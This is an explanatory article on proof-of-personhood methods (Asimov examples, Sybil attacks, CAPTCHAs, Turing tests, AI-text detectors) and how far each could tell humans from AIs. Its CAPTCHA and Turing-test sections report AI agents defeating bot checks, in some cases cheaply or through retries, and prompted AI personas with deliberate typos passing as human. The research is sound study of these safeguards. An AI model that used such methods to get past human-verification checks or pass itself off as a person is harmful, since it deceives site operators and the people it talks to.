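# Proof of personhood: how tests for being human work, and whom they would count

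## What an AI needs in order to put humans first

Proof of personhood is any method by which someone shows a service that they are human and, usually, that the service has not already counted them. Engineers devised these methods to keep bots (automated programs) out of places meant for people. The distorted letters on a sign-up page are a crude example, and iris scans and digital certificates of personhood are newer ones. These methods also matter for a human-priority AI, meaning an AI system whose values or rules put human interests ahead of those of other beings, including other AIs. Such a system has to determine whether each party it deals with is human. The tools against bots are the closest thing anyone has to a working method for this, although their designers did not have this use in mind.

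The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov saw the difficulty early. His robots obey three built-in laws, and the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. But the law includes no instructions for recognising a human being, and the plots of two of his stories depend on this omission.

In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), travellers land on Solaria, a planet whose people have disappeared and left their robots behind. The party includes D.G. Baley, a ship's captain from another world, Gladia, who was born on Solaria, and Daneel, a robot that looks like a man. A robot overseer attacks Baley, which the First Law should have made impossible. According to the plot summary on Fandom, a fan-written encyclopaedia, Daneel later explains that the overseer's definition of "human" had been altered to cover only those who spoke with a Solarian accent.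 The overseer accepted Gladia as human because she had the accent, which Baley lacked. Baley points out that the rule also endangers Solarians, since any of them might slip out of the accent for a moment.

In the short story "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), robots make the opposite mistake and count themselves as human. A manufacturer wants to bring robots to Earth, where the laws would oblige them to obey all kinds of people equally. The company's research director builds a series of robots, nicknamed George, that can learn to judge whose orders deserve obedience. Two of them discuss the question and decide that a robot should prefer the orders of an educated, principled and rational person, regardless of skin tone or physical disability. These criteria sound enlightened, but they also admit the Georges, who are about as educated, principled and rational as anyone on Earth and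 differ physically in having metal bodies. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an analysis of the stories for computing professionals, quotes the decisive step, in which a robot resolves to "disregard shape and form in judging between human beings" and then recognises his fellow robot as a human "more fit than the others".

Baley's case is a false rejection, in which a human fails the test. The Georges' is a false acceptance, in which something that is not a human passes. If a test also counts people, passing the same human twice is a false acceptance too. A designer can usually reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. If the Solarians had made their overseer stricter about vowels, it would have let through fewer foreigners who were good at mimicry, but it would also have killed more Solarians whose vowels were changed by a head cold.

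The overseer also refused to recognise Daneel as human, which was correct, since Daneel is a robot, but only by luck. Daneel failed because he did not sound Solarian, and a robot with a Solarian voice would presumably have passed. A correct result is therefore weak evidence that a test measures the right thing.

### A definition and a test

A definition of "human" states what makes something a human. An operational test is a procedure that someone can carry out on the case in front of them and that gives a yes or a no. Clarke quotes the definition that the robots in *Robots and Empire* adopt once they understand the danger of narrow ones: human beings are "all members of the species, Homo sapiens". That definition is hard to improve on for ordinary cases, but a robot at a door can't use it as a test, because species membership is a matter of descent and biology and the robot can only see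 a face and hear a voice. An AI that deals with people through text has even less information, so it has to rely on some sign that tends to go along with being human.

An AI can treat a sign of humanity as evidence, in which case a missing sign lowers the odds that a stranger is human and other evidence can raise them again. Or it can let the sign define what counts as human. The Solarian overseer did this, so nothing else about Baley could count in his favour, not even a blood sample or a family tree. By its own definition, the overseer made no mistake. Only someone with a different definition would call the attack on Baley a false rejection. The main problem with letting a test define what it was supposed to detect is that the system then has no way to discover its errors.

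This arrangement can arise without anyone choosing it. A service runs a check and stores the result in a field labelled "human: yes/no". Another program reads the field but has no access to the check, or to the reasons why someone might have failed it. In that program, "human" just means having passed the check. The Georges reach a similar result by argument. They start with criteria for judging which humans give sound orders, and end up using those criteria to define what a human is.

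A sign is evidence that someone is human only if humans show it more often than the non-humans who might be tested. Clarke recounts an early Asimov story in which a humanoid robot passes itself off as a human and runs for public office. A political opponent tries to expose it but cannot do so from its behaviour, because the Laws of Robotics make any robot act much as a good human being would. The value of a sign therefore depends on which non-humans it has to rule out, and a sign that separates people from one decade's bots may not separate them from the next decade's, even if people have not changed.

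### Being human and being counted once

The discussion so far has been about humanness, or whether someone is a human at all. Most proof-of-personhood systems are designed to also establish uniqueness, or whether someone has already been counted in the same system. Which of the two an AI needs depends on the rule it is trying to follow.

To follow the rule "do not harm humans", an AI only needs to know whether someone is human. If a woman meets the AI on Monday under one name and on Tuesday under another, the AI spares her twice, and nobody is worse off. But to follow "give every human one equal share" or "do what most humans in this town want", the AI also needs to count each person only once. If 100 people live in the town with one account each, and one of them opens 100 more, he holds 101 of the 200 accounts. He then gets just over half of the shares and wins every vote. Even a perfect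 test of humanness would not have stopped him, because all 101 accounts belong to a real human.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack: one actor poses as many in order to gain many votes, shares or accounts. The classic treatment is Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, on peer-to-peer networks, in which many separately owned computers share a task without a central machine. Such networks give the same job to several computers so that a few faulty or hostile ones will do little damage. This protection fails if one hostile computer can present itself as a large fraction of the network. Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. For example, a network might require each supposed participant to do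 a fixed amount of computation as proof that it is separate, but someone with machines a hundred times as powerful as the minimum can do the work of a hundred participants.

The term "proof of personhood" came from an attempt to escape this. *Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) introduced it at a workshop on blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. Bitcoin defends its ledger against Sybil attacks by giving influence in proportion to computing power, while other currencies give it in proportion to the coins someone already holds. Borge and colleagues objected that both arrangements favour the rich. They wanted each human to have the same chance of creating new coins, and they proposed to achieve this by holding a party.

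Volunteers announce a place and a time. Anyone may enter until a fixed moment, and people may leave at any time. The attendees then file past the organisers, who record one cryptographic key for each person and mark them with an ink stamp, and move into a second room from which they may not rejoin the queue. Everyone leaves with exactly one token. Nobody has to give a name or show their face. When someone later signs with the token to open an account with an online service, the service's software derives a tag from the signature. The same token always produces the same tag at that service, so the service can detect a second attempt without learning which attendee is signing. The scheme relies on what Borge and colleagues call the "real world limitation of owning only one body", so organisers in distant regions can hold their parties at the same hour to prevent anyone from attending two.

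The closed doors, the ink and the second room are all there to ensure uniqueness. No step checks whether those attending are human. The organisers see a figure in the queue, possibly a masked one, and assume it is human. That was a safe assumption in 2017, and perhaps it still is, but a human-priority AI would be relying on it even though nobody set out to test it.

Uniqueness also differs from humanness in that it is a relation between an individual and a register of everyone already counted. An examiner can in principle establish that someone is human by examining that individual closely enough, but this would not show that the person is unique. In the talk *Proof of Personhood*, Ford (2021), a member of the team that introduced the term, asks how Clark Kent could prove that he is not also Superman. The examiner would have to compare Kent with everyone else on the register or get everyone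 into closed rooms at the same time, which was the point of the party. Even if each register lists a person only once, someone on two separate registers is counted twice.

An AI that used a uniqueness test to decide whom to protect would therefore misread some of its results. If a man who enrolled last year loses his phone and tries to enrol again, the system turns him away as a duplicate. That refusal is correct for a vote, but it becomes a false rejection if the AI takes it to mean "not a human".

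### Liveness, papers and moral standing

People can confuse humanness with related properties such as liveness. A liveness check provides evidence that a living body is present at the sensor, rather than a picture, a recording or a model. Borge and colleagues noted the need for one when they considered an existing project that held its gatherings by video, because somebody would have to make sure that each video was a livestream and not a recording. Liveness alone doesn't show that the body is human, since a dog is alive too. But a test for humanness needs a liveness check, because otherwise someone could easily pass it with a photograph of a human face.

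Legal identity is a state's record of who someone is, such as a name, a date of birth and a number. Proof of personhood is supposed to establish only that someone is a person. A real person may have no legal identity because their birth was never registered, and a forger can produce papers for someone who does not exist. Ford lists what various schemes require of participants, including a passport or birth certificate, a smartphone, money, spare time, physical mobility and friends. He notes that any of these requirements can exclude real people.

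Moral personhood is the hardest to keep separate from the personhood these tests check, because the English word is the same. The literature on the tests has been careful about the difference. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes digital credentials that show the holder is a real person without showing which one. It uses "person" to mean a human being, and a long footnote distinguishes this from the word's meanings in law and moral philosophy. In law, a person is any being that the law regards as capable of rights or duties, including a corporation. In moral philosophy, the word may extend to non-human animals, and philosophers disagree considerably about which traits give a being full moral status. The paper takes no view on whether future AI systems should count as moral persons or receive legal personhood.

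That disclaimer limits what a test result can show. If an AI system fails a proof of personhood, the result shows at most that the system is not a human, but gives no evidence about whether it can suffer or deserves consideration. A rule that puts humans first rests on a prior judgment about how much being human matters, and the test can't show whether that rule is just.

### Four questions for every test

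A description of what the test measures should name the raw observation, not the conclusion someone hopes to draw from it. For example, the overseer's test measured vowels, and the party measures whether a body was inside a room before the doors closed.

How far a test for being human can be trusted depends on why humans have the trait it measures and why others lack it. Solarians had their accent because they grew up on Solaria, not because they were human, so the test failed as soon as a human from elsewhere arrived. Adler and colleagues give a better reason for trusting personhood credentials: AI systems cannot convincingly pass as people offline or break the best current cryptography. But these are limits of machines as of 2024, not facts about humans, and progress in robotics could remove the first.

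Whoever runs the test can change who counts as human. Clarke quotes a worry, again from *Robots and Empire*, that the Laws might be "whatever those who design robots define them to be", and adds that a designer could describe humans by skin colour or height as easily as by accent. Asimov used height in another novel, where a master on a world of uniformly tall people persuades his robot that a short visitor is not a human being. Where uniqueness matters, Douceur's result makes the question of who runs the test hard to avoid, because the usual remedy for Sybil attacks is an authority that everybody has to trust.

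The engineers who built these tests expected errors to do little harm. A false acceptance lets in some spam, and a false rejection annoys a customer, who tries again. If a human-priority AI relied on the same tests, a false acceptance could lead it to favour an impostor, and a false rejection could leave a human without protection. A puzzle that wrongly stops one visitor in twenty is tolerable on a sign-up page, but it would be far too unreliable for a robot deciding whether to brake.

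## CAPTCHAs: testing for a human ability

A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle that a website gives a visitor who wants to open an account or post a comment. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". If the visitor copies out some warped letters, or picks the photographs with a bus in them, the site treats the visitor as human. The test works only if people have an ability that programs lack.

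Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues turned the assumption into a definition in *CAPTCHA* (2003). One practical problem they had in mind was automated voting in online polls. In 1999 a website ran a poll on the best graduate school for computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote in it. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. A CAPTCHA on the ballot would have kept the programs out, but it would not have stopped a student from voting repeatedly by hand.

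Under this definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of all humans pass it with probability above β, and if any program that passes with probability above η could be used to solve a hard problem in AI. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that researchers in the field agree such a program is difficult to find. The second condition follows a practice in cryptography, where designers try to show that anyone who broke a cipher could also factor very large numbers, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Similarly, anyone who writes a program that reads warped letters has made progress on machine reading, which is useful in itself. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation, because either the test keeps working or somebody solves a problem in AI.

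"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" acknowledges that programs might eventually pass these tests. It argues that nobody can prove a program will never pass a test that humans pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it. It also notes that many AI researchers expected all the hard AI problems to be solved eventually. A CAPTCHA was therefore only meant to exploit a gap between people and the programs of its day.

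In theory, even a small gap between β and η is enough, because a site can set several puzzles in a row and admit only visitors who solve most of them. If a program succeeds one time in ten, requiring two successes in a row cuts its chance to one in a hundred. Von Ahn and colleagues show that repetition can widen any positive gap as far as the designer likes, though it doesn't help if there is no gap. The number of puzzles needed grows in proportion to 1/(β − η)², so halving the gap means four times as many puzzles.

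### From warped letters to hidden scores

The search engine AltaVista ran the first practical test of this kind, and Yahoo later used one designed by von Ahn's team, in which people read a distorted word. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed as an arms race. Neural networks learned to read warped text better than people do, so designers switched to photographs, assuming that programs could not recognise objects in varied scenes. When programs learned to do that too, some companies switched to small logic puzzles, in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons.

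Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, also scores visitors. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, explain its two main versions. Version 2 shows a box labelled "I'm not a robot" and scores the session from the browser's characteristics, cookies and browsing history. A visitor with a high score gets a tick at once, and anyone else has to pick the right tiles from a grid of pictures. Version 3 normally shows the visitor nothing. It monitors behaviour in the background and gives the site a score from 0.0 to 1.0, where 1.0 means very likely human. The site's owner chooses the cut-off.

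Hidden scoring mostly measures whether a browser has a history like that of a person's browser, and hardly tests an ability at all. Sivakorn and Gottlieb warn that a bot may pass simply because its browser is signed in to a trusted Google account. In their experiments with fresh browsers that had no account or history, reCAPTCHA consistently required picture puzzles, so a person who uses a new computer or clears her cookies out of caution presumably has to solve them too.

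Hidden scoring also does not meet the 2003 definition, which requires everything about the test to be public except the random choice of puzzle. Von Ahn and colleagues ruled out other secrets because someone who learned one could pass the test without any advance in AI.

### How the machines caught up

In 2016 Sivakorn and two co-workers reported that a neural network could solve reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles with 70.78% accuracy. According to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, Plesner and colleagues reported near-perfect solve rates in 2024. For one type of puzzle, Plesner's group used a classifier they had trained on about 14,000 labelled pictures of 13 kinds of object. Sivakorn and Gottlieb then passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions using free, general-purpose vision models on an ordinary laptop, without special training.

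Their models solved single puzzles much less often than that, 58% of the time for one type and 43.5% for the other. Second chances probably explain much of the difference, since one session can include several puzzles. A program with a 58% chance at each try has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Repeated puzzles therefore make a test harder for programs only if the site requires several successes, and make it easier if the site allows retries after a failure.

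Multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, made specialised solvers less necessary. A browser agent is such a model connected to a browser so that it can click and type. *Open CaptchaWorld* tested these agents on 20 types of puzzle in May 2025. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles on average, and every agent scored far lower. Nine months later, Liu and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one of these types, in which the solver must find a particular animal, and that models solved 80–90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two tiles to complete a row.

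Models still have trouble with CAPTCHAs when the puzzles are harder or when the test also checks how they were solved. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten families of puzzle in June 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90.0% on clean web pages, and four models transcribed distorted text without an error. On harder variants of five of the families, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 62.0%. *HLL* also tested eight families with a rule that a correct answer counted only if the clicks and drags behind it looked right. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45.0%. The models had not been trained to produce the right behaviour, and they got it right less often than they got the answers right.

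Training can matter more than the size of a model. For *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 50,000 puzzles of 20 types and used part of them to train a small open model. Its score rose from 11.4% to 71.7%, slightly above the three commercial models tested, which scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. Two human annotators solved 94.1%. The untrained model's low score is weak evidence about how well it could see the puzzles, because it solved 56.6% of those that submit themselves but at most 0.5% of those that require pressing a submit button.

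That still leaves a gap of 22 points, so repetition should work, but it would take many puzzles. Suppose a site wanted to turn away no more than 1% of people and admit no more than 1% of bots. If every person had a 94.1% chance of solving each puzzle and every bot a 71.7% chance, the site would have to set more than 50 puzzles per visitor. Against a bot with a 10% chance, five would be enough.

Evidence on the newest models is patchy and mixed. In September 2026 an OpenAI researcher published a video of the company's own model, GPT-6 Astra, clearing all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", according to unwire.hk's *CAPTCHA 驗證機制面臨過時危機 OpenAI GPT-6 Astra 零失誤全通 48 關人機測試* (2026). The game parodies CAPTCHAs and does not protect any website. In the same month, Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quoted a description of an advanced Claude model that tried to find the odd shape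 in a set and rechecked the images so many times that the puzzle expired. *DarKnight* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored below 50% on puzzles from dark-web sites.

Failures like these don't show that a puzzle is beyond machines. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) describes a test in which two researchers in Bern gave several models ten picture-rotation puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven right, while GPT-4o and Grok got one each. A conventional program, using techniques older than any language model, took 0.006 seconds and got all ten right. A site that had tested this puzzle only against language models would have badly overestimated its protection.

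### Puzzles against the clock

A person can react to a picture within seconds, while an AI agent may take a minute. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, January 2026) proposes a test that relies on this difference and is repeated indefinitely. In each time window, every account must solve at least one new puzzle within a short deadline or become inactive. Software ties each puzzle to one account and one window, so nobody can stockpile or reuse answers.

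The scheme is mainly a defence against Sybil attacks. Its guarantee holds only if people usually beat the deadline while programs rarely do, and if one person can solve only a few puzzles per window. If that limit is τ puzzles, an attacker with m people can keep at most m × τ accounts active. With a limit of three, 300 fake accounts would require 100 people in every window. One person can still keep several accounts, but keeping fake accounts active takes repeated human work, whereas most tests require work only when an account is created.

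Maleki and colleagues tested four kinds of puzzle on 30 people aged 18 to 45, who each attempted 20 of every kind with time limits of 5 to 30 seconds. People matched distorted pictures correctly 92% of the time, compared with 12% for vision-language models. On short reasoning tasks, people scored 85% and the models 18%. People scored 95% on tasks such as following moving targets and 100% on tasks such as reading a phrase aloud, and the models scored close to zero on both kinds.

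The scheme's proof treats the contribution of programs as negligible, but a program that succeeds 18% of the time could keep about 1,800 of 10,000 fake accounts active in each window without human help. The guarantee needs programs to have a success rate very close to zero, and only the tests with moving targets and spoken phrases kept it that low. Even those results may reflect the set-up more than the limits of machines. The researchers attributed a significant part of the failures to slow responses alone, and a vision-language model reached through its standard interface typically cannot read a phrase aloud.

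The results from September 2026 do not settle whether newer models have overtaken these puzzles, because they concern other tasks. But one of the levels GPT-6 Astra cleared in the parody game was a dance-machine rhythm game, which depends on timing, and the Bern program answered faster than any human could. Neither result fits well with the idea that machines are slow by nature. Maleki and colleagues concede that progress in AI could close the gap for any one kind of puzzle. They propose rotating the puzzles so that at least one kind in use is always too hard for programs, which would require someone to keep finding such puzzles for as long as the system ran.

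### The people a puzzle turns away

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has published accounts of this problem since 2005, most recently in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021). According to W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"*, most such tests also block people who are blind, deaf or hard of hearing, and people with low vision, a cognitive disability or dyslexia. Web publishers are supposed to give each picture a description that software can read aloud to blind visitors, but a description of a CAPTCHA's warped letters would also give bots the answer.

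Sites therefore offer a recording as an alternative, which they also have to distort. Downes (2019), in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, quotes W3C's complaint that Hotmail distorted its audio test to prevent the same abuse. A visitor who can neither see the letters nor hear the recording has no other way to pass. Downes says he struggles badly with these tests himself because his eyes aren't good enough to count school buses in tiny images. Puzzles based on English words also exclude people who don't read English.

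The benchmarks don't help much in estimating how many people this affects. CaptchaArena's 94.1% comes from two annotators, and none of the 30 people in the timed experiment was over 45. An average that high could also mean either that everyone fails about one puzzle in 17, which a second try would nearly always fix, or that one person in 17 fails every puzzle, however many tries they get.

The 2003 definition allows for a test that some people can never pass. It requires that at least a share α of humans can pass, so a test with α = 0.9 qualifies even if a tenth of humanity always fails. Von Ahn and colleagues remark that colour-blind people might do badly on a test that relies on colours. They also show that repeating a test drives the errors of bots and of capable humans towards zero, but repetition does not change α. A human-priority AI that relied on such a test would wrongly classify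 the excluded people as non-human every time.

Checks on behaviour may not solve this. Someone who navigates by keyboard, or with software that reads the page aloud, makes few or none of the mouse movements that such a check might rely on.

### Why harder puzzles reject people first

A puzzle admits anyone who has enough of some ability. People vary in that ability, and their levels hardly change from year to year, while the best program keeps improving. As long as the program is worse than nearly everybody, the designer can set a pass mark that stops it and admits nearly everybody. Eventually the program overtakes the people who find the puzzle hardest, such as those with poor sight, and any pass mark high enough to stop it also stops them. Each further improvement forces the designer either to let the program in or to exclude more people. This process is complete for distorted text, since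 several models make no errors on it and blind people cannot attempt it.

A designer can stay ahead of agents for a while by testing a different ability. Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle around things that agents do badly, such as combining what they see over several moments or dragging a piece precisely into place. People solved 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average, and the best agent solved 5.9%. The gap is partly due to selection, because the team kept a type only if people solved more than 90% of a sample and a strong model solved less than 30%. But designers should select for such gaps, and the results show that they still existed in February 2026.

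The gap soon narrowed. In September 2026 the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 54.5% on 15 of the 27 types for a model trained to operate screens, compared with 20.4% for the best general-purpose model. Those 15 types may have been easier than the full set, so these results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the choice of puzzles alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in seven months.

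CAPTCHAs may even speed up the development of models that can solve them. A good CAPTCHA is a program that produces endless puzzles and marks the answers automatically, which is also what an engineer needs to train a model by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues used the marking software to supply the reward in the last stage of training.

Defenders reply that a CAPTCHA does not have to be unbeatable. Spammers and ticket touts work in bulk, so it is enough to make each success cost more than it earns. Liu and colleagues report that running GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on their puzzles cost about $3,122 for a 5.9% success rate, and they expect such costs to ruin an attacker. This argument is sound while solving remains that expensive, but Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 agent, Halligan, that solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types for 2.4 cents per attempt. At that rate a thousand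 successes cost about $40, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb's own solver had no cost per attempt. Liu and colleagues also weaken the defense by writing that even a 50% pass rate for machines is a critical failure, since a single success can expose sensitive data.

The reply would only partly help a human-priority AI. A small price on each false identity could deter an impostor who needed thousands of them, as he would if the AI were counting votes. But he would need to pass only once if the AI were deciding whether one stranger is human and therefore has first claim on its help, and he could afford to pay far more per test than a spammer.

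## Conversation: can an AI tell a person from an AI?

An AI that deals with a stranger by text often can't set a puzzle or see a face, so it has only the stranger's words to go on. The oldest test for that situation is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, though he meant it as a precise substitute for the question "Can machines think?" In his original game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be her, and tries to work out which of them is the woman. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that his criterion was whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the original game. The familiar figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. In the version that researchers usually run today, the interrogator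 has to say who is human.

*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* says the orthodox reading takes the game as a definition of thinking, so that a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human being's. The game can be used as a test of humanness without accepting that reading. Researchers have long treated a machine that passes as an achievement in AI, but for a human-priority AI using the game to identify people, the same result is a false acceptance.

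### People as judges

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three AI systems, suitably prompted, had a pass rate of at least 50%, which means that people did no better than chance at picking the human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which reuses transcripts from that work, describes the experiment. Each of 284 participants completed eight five-minute rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted with two witnesses side by side, one a human and one a program, and then chose the one they thought was human. The programs included GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMA-405B and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules for matching and replacing words. In some rounds, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA were also told to play an introverted, nerdy student familiar with internet culture.

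In the 2025 preprint of the study, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with this persona as the human 73% of the time. Exactly one witness in each pair was human, so each time they picked GPT-4.5 they also wrongly rejected a real person.

In the transcripts that Hager and colleagues kept, interrogators were right 68.5% of the time against programs without a persona and 39.9% of the time against programs with one. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better judges.

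People also have to judge conversations they took no part in, for example when they read an argument on social media. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 109 students transcripts from an earlier Turing test, in which one interrogator had questioned one witness at a time. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original interrogators. The students judged the best program, a version of GPT-4, to be human in 78% of cases, but judged actual humans to be human in only 58%. Reading instead of interrogating may not account for the whole drop in accuracy, because the two groups came from different populations, but readers do lose the chance to ask their own questions.

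### The machine as judge

In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), Watt proposed a version of the Turing test in which the machine is the judge. He argued that human observers bias the ordinary test because they have an evolved faculty for predicting what others will do, which he called naive psychology, and it inclines them to see minds in whatever they are talking to. Watching how a machine attributes minds would show whether it has a similar faculty.

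His pass mark follows from that aim. The machine has to distinguish humans from any program that people can distinguish from humans, but it has to mistake a program that passes the ordinary test for a human, so it passes by making the same mistakes as people. The standard is sensible for a psychologist who wants to know whether a machine thinks about minds as we do. It would be a poor one for a human-priority AI, because an AI that met it would mistake GPT-4.5 playing a student for a human.

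In the first large trials, AI judges did not meet even Watt's standard. Rathi and colleagues gave 500 of the same transcripts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Half of the witnesses were human, so random guessing would have been right half the time, but GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time and GPT-4 36.4%. As a judge, GPT-4 classed real humans as human 34.8% of the time and the best GPT-4 witness as human 70.9% of the time. Both judges identified ELIZA as an AI every time.

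A score that far below chance is odd. Reversing every GPT-4 verdict would have given the right answer 63.6% of the time, nearly as often as the people who had asked the questions were right. The transcripts evidently contained usable evidence, but GPT-4 tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a judge can fail to tell whether a text came from a person or an AI. In a failure of encoding, the text holds no trace of its source, so no judge can do better than chance. In a failure of readout, the trace is there but the judge misses or misreads it, so a better judge may succeed.

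To separate the two, they collected written answers to questions about short stories that involve irony, deception or misunderstanding. Judges saw a story with one human and one AI answer and had to pick out either the AI's answer or the human's. The experiments involved 3,824 people, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table gives each judge's sensitivity, or d′, a measure from signal detection theory. Zero means guessing, higher is better, and a negative value means the judge is systematically wrong.

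| Judge | AI that wrote the answers | d′ when asked to find the AI's answer | d′ when asked to find the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. Human judges correctly took length as a sign of AI, but GPT-4, when asked to find the human answer, tended to choose the longer one. GPT-5 did not make this mistake, and it did better than people when they were beginning to lose the ability to tell the answers apart.

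Encoding had barely failed, since a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could identify the source of 98.3% of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of pairs with GPT-5. This helps a human-priority AI less than it might seem, because the most informative signs against GPT-5 were that people make more typing errors and the model uses denser punctuation. These are writing habits and, like a Solarian accent, have little to do with being human. Anyone can instruct a program to misspell a word now and then, and plenty of people proofread.

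Zhao and colleagues also asked the judges for their reasons. GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. If such a judge wrongly classed a person as a machine and the person asked why, the answer might therefore have little to do with the decision.

### Coached impostors

Later models are better at telling people from programs in conversation, at least when the program has no persona. Hager and colleagues gave AI judges 557 pairs of transcripts, each with one human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human in 77.9% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%, compared with 54.6% for the original interrogators. Both models were right more than 93% of the time when the program had no persona, but only 59.0% and 57.6% of the time when it had one.

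GPTZero, a commercial detector, did best overall at 89.4%. It estimates how probable each word would be if a language model had written the text. The student persona did not affect its accuracy. But it identified ELIZA correctly only 59% of the time, whereas both language models did so every time. ELIZA produces its sentences by fixed rules, so they lack the statistical traces that GPTZero looks for. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models more than it detects AI in general. A human-priority AI that relied on it could mistake any program built on other principles for a person.

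This benchmark is easier than the task a human-priority AI would face, for two reasons. The judges were newer than the programs they judged and may have seen output from those programs in training. They also compared two witnesses, knowing that exactly one was human, whereas an AI approached by one stranger has no second witness for comparison. When GPTZero had to classify single dialogues, its accuracy was 77.4%.

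An experiment at Université Paris Cité came closer to that situation. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, seven language models conducted 238 interviews, asking up to ten questions in each. Their hidden partner was either one of 20 volunteers or another AI. In 49 interviews, the AI partner had only a minimal instruction to behave like a human, and the models identified it as an AI in three. They identified none of the other AI partners, which had detailed instructions to adopt a believable personality, keep their answers short and make occasional typing errors. They correctly identified the human in 123 of 140 interviews.

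The judges accepted 95 of 98 machines (97%) as human, but only 88% of the people. A verdict of "human" was slightly more likely for a machine than for a person, so it should not have made anyone more confident that the participant was a person. A verdict of "machine" was even more misleading, because the judges gave it to 12% of the people and 3% of the machines.

Among the judges, ChatGPT asked mainly about feelings and memories, Claude about reasoning, and Mistral's model about hobbies, but none of these approaches worked. Answer length did not help either, since the coached machines averaged 39 words and the volunteers 38.

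The models used in Paris dated from around the middle of 2025. The gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 suggest that the best models of late 2026 would do better in a repeat, though it is hard to say how much better. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped against a persona, which is a reason for caution because an impostor with anything to gain would use one.

Hearing the stranger's voice helps human judges. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested judges on spoken dialogues, and people were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models classed most dialogues as human.

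### Detectors and the writers they accuse

Teachers and editors have a narrower problem than the Turing test's interrogator. They want to know whether an AI wrote a finished text. The early detectors they used relied mostly on how predictable the words were. Language models tend to choose likely words, so the detectors flagged texts full of likely words as probably AI-written.

People who write in a second language also tend to choose common words. In 2023 Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays written by non-native speakers for a language exam. On average the detectors flagged more than half the essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. They had in effect learned to recognise fluent native English, which is the same kind of error the Solarian overseer made.

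Detectors have improved a lot since then. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested language models and specialised detectors on more than 36,000 documents from 24 public collections. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each recognised 97% of the texts that were entirely an AI's work. Of 9,687 English documents by humans, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. The team included people from Pangram's maker and Google DeepMind, whose products did well, but that can't easily explain such a large improvement. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o (2024) correctly identified the source of both the wording and the ideas in 27% of documents, while the best models of November 2026 did so in 91%.

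With one error in nearly ten thousand documents, the test probably doesn't often misjudge any minority among the people who wrote them. It may still do worse on people whose writing was not included. The rate covers only English, because the researchers suspected that some of the texts in other languages had been machine-translated. The rate was also higher on recent material. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had classed as human, though some of those may really have been AI-written.

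The documents were also longer, which is another reason not to apply these results to conversation. They averaged 751 words, while all ten answers from one partner in the Paris interviews would have come to about half that.

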